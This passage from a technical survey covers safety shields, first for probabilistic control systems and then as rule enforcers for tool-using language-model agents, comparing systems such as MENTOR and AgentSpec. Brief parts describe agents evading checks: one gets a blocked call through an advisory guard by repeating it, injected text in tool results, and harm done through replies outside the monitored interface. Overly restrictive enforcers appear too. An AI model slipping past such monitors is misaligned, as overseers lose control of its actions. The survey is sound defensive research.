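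The budget also resolves the coin-toss problem. An agent that intends to take the fatal door on the left has to assign its whole budget to the left room before the toss, leaving nothing for the right room. Under mild conditions and with an exact $\beta$, every safe policy can therefore pass the shield. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive only the agent's choice of action, not its plan for the other branches.

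Two definitions determine whether this shield can run out of allowed choices. Each of its decisions uses a pair $(x,m)$, where $x$ is a state and $m$ is a memory containing the budget and the state of the rule's automaton.

- A shield is *non-blocking* if the starting pair has a non-empty allowed set, and if every allowed choice at every pair with a non-empty set leads with probability 1 to another such pair, whatever the adversary does.
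- A shield is *realizable*, as defined earlier, if an agent that has complied so far can always go on complying, whatever the adversary does.

Every non-blocking shield is realizable. The allowed set is non-empty at the start, and each compliant choice keeps it non-empty, so by induction it is non-empty at any later step $t$. From there, the agent can continue indefinitely by fixing one allowed choice for every pair with a non-empty set and always taking it, since each choice leads to another such pair. The converse fails because an unreachable pair may lead to an empty set without affecting any actual run.

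An absolute risk threshold on each action can leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose an action has an 8 percent chance of leading to a state where the lowest achievable risk is 50 percent, and is otherwise harmless. Its risk is 4 percent, so a 5 percent threshold allows it. But if the agent reaches the bad state, no action there meets the threshold. With a violation budget of 5 percent, the agent may take the same action, but it has to assign a budget of at least 50 percent to the bad state. The safest action there is then still allowed, and the high budget, rather than an empty set, indicates the danger.

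No robust shield exists if $\beta$ at the starting state exceeds the limit, which often happens when the bounds come from too little data.

### Learning the bounds

The method draws $N$ samples of every action in every state from a simulator and computes a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, for each transition. If none of the samples led to a crash, the upper end of the interval is

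$$1-(\tau/2)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the accepted probability that the interval is wrong. For $\tau=0.05$, this gives 31 percent after 10 samples, 3.6 percent after 100 and 0.37 percent after 1,000. But all the intervals have to be right at once, so the designer must divide the 5 percent among them. With 1,000 transitions, the upper end after 100 samples rises from 3.6 to 10 percent.

No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. The designer therefore has to know which transitions exist, or assume that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. Once the lower bounds on the observed successors' probabilities add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, any other successor would have a probability below $p_{\min}$, which the assumption rules out.

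The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man maze, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With few samples, the bounds were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit, as in the slippery version of Pac-Man. Where robust shields existed, the agents met the limit, and as the number of samples grew, their reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents whose shields treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned a high reward but frequently broke the limit when samples were few or moderate in number. The safety measurements used 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, which is too few to measure a violation rate of a few percent. The evidence that robust shields are safe is therefore the proof, which holds with the chosen confidence of 95 percent.

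This approach needs a simulator that can start from any state. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities while the agent learns, and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first their robust shield classifies almost every action as unsafe and mostly uses its fallback. To collect data on actions the shield would block, the agent ignores it on 5 percent of steps and acts at random. The agent therefore has no safety guarantee during training.

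More caution didn't always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and visited it often. These visits narrowed the intervals along the route, so it looked safer than less explored alternatives, and the robust shield kept the agent on it. With the standard settings, the final policy was unsafe in about 8 percent of episodes, above the 5 percent threshold.

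### When the shield cannot see the state

A shield with an imperfect sensor may know only a set $B$ of states the system could be in. An action is safe to allow only if it is safe in every state in $B$. For example, suppose a robot is in a row of six cells, with pits in cells 1 and 6. It can move one cell left or right or stay where it is, and its sensor reads "cell 3".

| Sensor error | Possible cells | Allowed set | Allowed set if the robot cannot stay still |
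|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | left, stay, right | left, right |
| Up to 1 cell | 2, 3, 4 | stay, right | right |
| Up to 2 cells | 2, 3, 4, 5 | stay | none |

(The robot has not fallen yet, so cell 1 is ruled out.) In the last row, every possible cell has a safe move, but no move is safe in all of them. A better sensor would make the set non-empty without changing the robot or the rule. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves more generally that if an agent can succeed from a set of possible states, it can also succeed from every subset, so extra uncertainty can remove options but never add them.

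The shield can narrow the set by remembering earlier readings and actions. After action $u$ and a new reading $o$, the possible states are

$$B'=\{x'\mid x'\in\mathsf{Post}(x,u)\text{ for some }x\in B,\text{ and } x' \text{ can produce the reading } o\}.$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tracks the set this way. The method requires knowing which transitions and readings are possible, but not how likely they are.

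Intersecting the allowed sets of the individual states can still leave a robot with no safe action later. Suppose two corridors look identical and each ends in a fork, but only the left branch is safe in one and only the right branch in the other. Driving on is safe in both corridors for a robot that knows where it is. A robot that doesn't know will reach the fork, where neither branch is safe in both cases. To prevent this, the shield has to solve the game over sets of possible states, which shows that the robot should turn back earlier. This takes a lot of computation because 20 states that look alike form more than a million sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the computation manageable by splitting the shield into smaller ones that limit the size of these sets.

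If the sensor is a neural network, the designer also has to work out which states a reading could correspond to. Scarbro and colleagues do this for a simulated aeroplane that steers along a taxiway by camera. They use *conformal prediction*, which compares the network's outputs with the true positions on a set of test images, then returns a set of positions instead of a single position. For a new image from the same distribution, this set contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. The shield allows only the actions that are allowed at every position in the set. With this shield, the aeroplane was less likely to reach an unsafe state than with one that uses only the network's best estimate.

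Requiring 99.9 percent instead of 99 makes the sets of possible positions larger and leaves fewer allowed actions. The 99 percent applies to each image separately, so over 100 images the true position would fall outside the set about once on average. The aeroplane's steering also affects which images it sees, so they may not come from the same distribution as the test images.

### Delay

A late reading has the same effect as an imprecise one. With a delay of $\delta$ steps, the shield has only the state from $\delta$ steps ago and the agent's actions since then, so it has to account for every state they could have led to. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields for a known maximum delay. They first solve the game without delay, then increase the delay one step at a time. A state that is lost with a short delay is also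 lost with a longer one, so they delete it before continuing.

Tests of the shields in the driving simulator CARLA used steps of half a second. Another car approaching a junction can accelerate or brake by 2 metres per second squared. With a delay of three steps, that car may be up to 2.25 metres from where it would be at constant speed, and its speed may have changed by up to 3 metres per second. Longer delays therefore made the shield brake earlier. Because the other car rarely behaved in the worst possible way, the shield often released the brake and then applied it again.

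Computing the shield for the junction took 13 seconds with a one-step delay and 167 seconds with a three-step delay. The car avoided a collision in every scenario tested. In a second test with pedestrians, the system occasionally entered states with no allowed action, but no violation followed. The researchers attribute these states to errors from dividing distances and speeds into discrete steps. The model deliberately overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking, so the real car had options that the model excluded.

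### When shield and agent share a faulty sensor

All of these methods widen the set of possible states to cover the sensor's errors, so they depend on a correct description of those errors. If the true state lies outside the set, the shield checks the agent's actions against the wrong states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) likewise states that a meaningful guarantee requires an accurate model of the uncertainty in perception.

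The problem is worst when the agent and the shield use the same sensor. Suppose fog hides a stationary car from a camera. The agent receives an image of a clear road and proposes to keep its speed. The shield receives the same image, computes a full allowed set and approves. The log therefore contains no empty set and no intervention. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes the same gap for controllers, where a proof that assumes perfect perception gives no guarantee once a neural network supplies the readings. Fog, for instance, can make the network estimate the lane incorrectly.

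A monitor that checks each new state against the model catches some of these faults. It flags an obstacle that vanishes between two images, but not one that the camera never detected, because every reading is then consistent with a clear road.

A separate sensor for the shield helps only to the extent that its failures are independent of the other sensor's. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 1 in 10,000. If half of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also make the radar miss, both miss about 1 in 200, which is about 50 times as often. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn of a similar problem when one learned model both predicts the future and evaluates actions, since shared data and representations can make both parts fail together. Two neural networks trained on the same images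 may therefore make the same mistake even if they use separate cameras.

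## Temporal rules for tool-using language-model agents

Shields can also restrict *tool-using agents*, which are language models that act by issuing *tool calls*, structured requests such as "install this program" or "refund this order". A surrounding program carries out each call and returns the result before the model chooses its next one. The game between agent and environment is almost unchanged. The actions are tool calls, including a final call, "done", that ends the session. The environment chooses the results, and the state is the history of calls and results, or as much of it as is needed to check the rules.

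These agents are easier to shield than drones in one respect, because they can nearly always decline to make a call, while a drone can't pause in the wind. Rules that only forbid actions therefore nearly always leave the agent a harmless option, but finishing the task within those rules is harder.

### A rule as an automaton

Consider the rule "scan a program before installing it". Let *clean* be true when a scan reports no vulnerabilities. The rule is then

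$$\neg\textit{install}\ \mathsf{W}\ \textit{clean},$$

where $\mathsf{W}$ is weak until, so an agent that never installs anything also satisfies it. If the user has asked for the program, the specification needs a duty as well: $\Diamond\textit{installed}$, which becomes true when an installation succeeds. Together they give an automaton with three states besides the violation state:

| State | After a scan | After an install call | After "done" |
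|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleared (start) | cleared if the result is clean, otherwise uncleared | violation | violation |
| Cleared | cleared | installed if the call succeeds, otherwise cleared | violation |
| Installed | installed | installed | task complete |

Here is a short run:

1. The agent proposes to install the program. This would lead to a violation, so the enforcer blocks the call. The call never runs, and the state is still "uncleared".
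2. The agent scans the program and the result is clean. The state becomes "cleared".
3. The agent proposes "done". The duty to install is still open, so the enforcer blocks this too.
4. The agent installs the program successfully, and the state becomes "installed".
5. The agent proposes "done" again, and the enforcer accepts it.

The enforcer needs a separate copy of the automaton for each program, because a clean scan of one must not clear another. The table also shows that once a program is cleared, a later scan that finds a vulnerability doesn't revoke the clearance. The English sentence leaves this case open. A designer who wants the latest scan to count has to write a different formula.

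### MENTOR

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of shield from a written manual. One language model translates the manual into temporal formulas and constraints on tool-call arguments. A second writes test runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a program checks the labels against the formulas. A third model coordinates the revisions. *MENTOR* then converts the formulas into a game graph whose vertices record what the rest of the run must satisfy. At every vertex, a strategy template marks which tools are unsafe and which make progress.

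In the main example, an agent books a business trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. It permits business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The agent first tries to book a train, and MENTOR blocks the call. Its reply names the blocked call, gives the rule from the manual and suggests a distance check with both cities filled in. The distance is 700 kilometres, so the agent may fly. When it tries to book business class, a solver finds that the call's arguments break a rule, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. If a call is allowed but the agent still has duties to fulfil, MENTOR adds a reminder and a useful next call to the result.

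This version, the *prompt shield*, works only if the agent follows the advice. A *token shield* acts while the model is writing the call. Models write text in small pieces called tokens, and the shield gives probability zero to any token that can only lead to an unsafe tool name. As in *Follow the STARs*, it also raises the probability of progressing calls, by more each time the agent passes them over. With the published settings, if the shield changes no other token, it raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 at first, and to 0.7 after the agent has passed it over three times. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable separately may be unsafe together.

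Anand and colleagues count a call as safe if the agent can still complete a run that follows the rules after making it. Requiring realizability would be of little use here because a booking service could refuse every request, so no call would be safe even at the start.

The evaluation of MENTOR covers eight domains from three benchmarks. In MANTRA, the main benchmark, a run succeeds only if it makes the required calls in the right order with suitable arguments, so the scores combine compliance with completion. The table gives the percentage of single runs that succeeded, averaged here over the four open-weight models tested as agents. *AgentSpec* (2025) uses hand-written rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent uses a language model to write constraints on arguments during the task, and DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call.

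| Domain | No shield | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, prompt | MENTOR, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software operations | 56 | 65 | 58 | 36 | 76 | 69 |
| Hospital | 51 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 72 | 70 |
| Retail | 31 | 39 | 34 | 26 | 48 | 49 |
| Airline | 45 | 51 | 46 | 36 | 65 | 63 |

The AgentSpec rules in this comparison came from MENTOR's own translation process, so better translation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. With the prompt shield, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 succeeded in 75 percent of airline runs. Without a shield, the proprietary models GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 47 and 67 percent.

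The size of the improvement is less certain when success means completing a task in all five runs, because the paper contains two sets of unshielded results that disagree. For the larger model, Qwen3.6, in the retail domain, the unshielded success rate is 21 percent in one set and 39 percent in the other, compared with about 40 percent with the prompt shield. The shield either nearly doubles this agent's reliability or barely changes it, depending on which set is used. Most of the other comparisons show a clear gain with either set.

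Anand and colleagues also found that the evaluator of another benchmark, SOP-Bench, doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In the benchmark's patient-intake domain, 68 percent of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the evaluator counted as successful had registered a patient with data that didn't match the earlier lookups. The researchers therefore left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

### Stalling

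The most common failure of the other shields was *stalling*. The shield blocks a call without giving an alternative, and the agent repeats that call or tries other blocked ones until its budget runs out. In one task, a user asked for business class on a flight too short to qualify. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 of those the agent never booked a flight, although economy was allowed.

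Explaining the refusal helps somewhat. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that names the broken rule and gives a hint. Across five models on customer-service tasks, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 with the explanation. The agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 9.1 percent of cases, up from 5.5 percent. Both percentages are low partly because many of the blocked actions should never happen.

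The most useful part of the message seems to be the suggested next step. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) studied a related problem, tools that fail without reporting an error. In its control experiments, agents benefited from a list of recovery tools but not from the description of the fault.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) guides the agent before it makes a mistake. A language model tracks the conversation's position in a workflow graph and names the first unmet step. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose from 42 to 62 percent on average across three domains. In telecom support, it rose from 19 to 61 percent. A guard that checked only calls that change data reached just 20 percent there, because the agent often makes no such calls in telecom troubleshooting. PolicyGuide is advisory, however, and an agent can get a blocked call through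 by immediately repeating it.

A model may also fail to follow correct advice. In a hospital task, MENTOR blocked Llama 3.1 from giving a patient food before checking the inventory and suggested the right check. The model instead made other calls and repeated the blocked one, and the patient went untreated. With the token shield, the model checked the inventory and gave the patient suitable food.

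### When no permitted call leads to completion

A stalled agent can still finish its task but doesn't take the steps to do so, whereas an agent whose allowed set is truly empty has no permitted call that can lead to a finished task. The difference is easy to miss because an enforcer that checks only prohibitions may still permit harmless calls, such as lookups, and the agent can keep making them even when the task can no longer be finished.

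*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a problem found while translating a retail policy into rules. The policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The translated rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. If enforced as written, the rule would have prevented the agent from completing any conversation.

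In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues deliberately created a milder case by allowing agents only to read data. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, mainly because many of the tasks required changing data.

Agents are poor at recognising when a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing essential tools. The nine models they tested wrongly continued at rates of up to 73.9 percent.

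The log of blocked calls doesn't settle the question either. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row because its judge wrongly ruled that even lookups needed the user's confirmation. But the agent kept repeating the same three calls and never tried to make the booking, so the log shows only that the judge had forbidden those three.

An enforcer that has an automaton can instead search forward from the current state, following every permitted call and every result that the model allows. There are three possible outcomes:

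- **Some strategy reaches "done" whatever the results.** If the agent keeps proposing blocked calls and the state doesn't change, it is stalling. The enforcer should name the first call of that strategy.
- **No path reaches "done".** The allowed set is truly empty, and further attempts are pointless. The enforcer should stop the agent and report which duty it can't fulfil.
- **Some paths reach "done", but the environment can block them all.** The task may still succeed, so the agent can try again, but only up to a limit.

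The scanning example belongs to the third case. If every scan reports a vulnerability, the agent can neither install the program nor finish. The designer can avoid this by writing the exception into the duty, for example $\Diamond(\textit{installed}\vee\textit{reported unsafe})$. Anand and colleagues require designers to write out exceptions this way, because a failed call doesn't discharge a duty by itself.

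The search has to cover arguments as well as tools. MENTOR's template may mark "book flight" as progressing even when no combination of date, class and payment method is permitted. If the solver finds no acceptable arguments for any call that could lead to completion, the set is empty, even though the template marks a call as progressing.

For rules that only impose preconditions, a simpler test is enough. It starts with the set of tools that have no unmet preconditions, adds every tool whose preconditions the tools in the set can establish, and repeats until nothing changes. If a tool that the task needs is still missing, no order of calls can satisfy its preconditions. The test finds the authentication deadlock, as well as deadlocks in which two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues' check misses the second kind because it examines one rule at a time.

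Whatever the cause, the agent needs a limit on retries. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and identified 68 failures in which a loop had no strong bound, many involving unlimited retries or tool calls. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that returns feedback up to a set number of times, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. In the MANTRA tests, MENTOR stopped enforcing completion after 25 calls and no longer blocked "done", even if duties were still open.

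Agents may also stop too early. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a method that lets an agent end a task only if it can show evidence of completion. Starting from incomplete tasks, agents stopped too early in none of 66 runs with this method and in 40 of 66 with the comparison controller. The check added about one decision per run.

### Checking the next call or looking further ahead

Most rule systems for these agents ask only whether the next call is permitted given what has already happened. AgentSpec works this way, and so do four more recent systems or their main components:

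- Sankar and colleagues write rules in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Three operators refer to the past: something was true at the previous event, was true at least once, or has stayed true since some event.
- Yu and colleagues attach conditions from a fixed list to tools. A rule blocks a tool either while its condition holds or until it does.
- Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a logical query language, on a graph that records which events influenced which. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data influenced it.
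- Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use rules about what must come before or after a call. If a solver finds that the proposed call breaks a rule, the model generates another, until one complies or the retries run out.

Checking past events is enough to enforce preconditions and prohibitions, because refusing a call is nearly always safe. Rules that create duties require looking ahead. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system that checks formulas of LTL on finite runs and blocks a call if every continuation would violate a formula, so an open duty doesn't trigger a block while the agent could still fulfil it. At the end of the session, the system lists the remaining duties and asks the agent to complete them.

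Their enforcer checks each formula separately, so it can let an agent reach a state where every next step breaks a rule. Suppose one rule requires a confirmation message immediately after every refund, and another forbids confirmation messages until a supervisor has approved them. An agent issues a refund without asking the supervisor. Neither rule is broken yet, so the enforcer allows the refund. At the next step, sending the confirmation breaks the second rule, while making any other call or ending the session breaks the first. Xiao and colleagues' advance test for conflicting rules would not detect this problem, because the agent can satisfy both rules by asking the supervisor first. An enforcer that used a single automaton for both rules would have blocked the refund.

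The results below come from different benchmarks and models, so they show what each system changed and not which is best.

| Work | Compliance, without and with the system | Task success, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | at least 33 forbidden calls executed; none | 72.7%; 70.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | violations in 66.3% of calls that change data; 2.6% | higher when a task must succeed in two to four runs |
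| Palumbo and colleagues, malicious text in tool results | 14.1% of attacks succeed; 0.9% | 83.7%; 62.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% conformance; 100% | 71.8%; 75.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues, seven service domains | 32% of forbidden tasks correctly blocked; 98% | 91%; 90% |

In Yu and colleagues' airline test, nearly all the calls that disappeared under the rules were non-compliant. The agent's calls that changed data fell from 353 to 116, but compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113. Enforcement with Palumbo and colleagues' system reduced success on the attack benchmark but raised it from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline customer service.

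*ProbGuard* (2025) predicts the probability that an agent will reach an unsafe state. It does this by learning from recorded runs how likely the agent is to move from one abstract state to another. It doesn't need a hand-written model of the environment, but the accuracy of its predictions depends on the quality of the recorded runs. Its experiments cover autonomous vehicles and household agents.

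### Where the guarantees weaken

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that their checker permits a call only if the call satisfies the formal policy. Palumbo and colleagues state that such a guarantee holds in practice only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts. Neither the proof nor these conditions ensure that the policy itself is correct.

When Yu and colleagues had a language model translate two customer-service policies into rules, 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13 percent for the retailer had structural defects. Some required the user's confirmation just to look something up, and others depended on arguments that the tool doesn't have. Simple checks against the list of tools caught these defects, but they can't catch a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. For example, a telecom policy required agents to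 check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are needed. Yu and colleagues found this error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded without it.

MENTOR's results also depend on the choice of translator. Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64 percent of software-operations tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, but on only 34 percent when a Claude Sonnet model wrote them. A translation that agrees with the test runs may still be wrong, because a language model also labels those runs.

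**Facts judged by another model.** MENTOR uses a second language model, the *labeler*, to turn the task description and free-text results into facts for the automaton. In the hospital domain, Qwen3 completed 80 percent of tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 was the labeler. With open-weight labelers without special training, the figure was 2 to 7 percent, far worse than with no shield. With a small labeler fine-tuned for the task, it was 68 percent. Sankar and colleagues instead take most facts from the underlying database, but their experiments used a model to simulate the user's confirmation, and that model sometimes produced wrong confirmations.

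A model of the environment may be incomplete, because a tool may fail, return something unexpected or change data in ways its description omits. Sankar and colleagues record each approved call before it runs, so that an agent can't repeat a payment while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. They also block tools whose effects they can't determine, such as general shell commands. This is safe but rules out many useful agents, including programming agents, which can do little without a shell.

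**Effects outside the monitored interface.** An agent can do harm through its replies as well as its tool calls. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks that did harm through the reply succeeded in 30.2 percent of customer-service and travel episodes with the shield and 41.0 percent without it. Of the attacks that Xiao and colleagues' system missed in recorded runs, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Their rule language can search replies for fixed patterns, such as an account number, but a pattern won't catch a confidential document that the agent has paraphrased.
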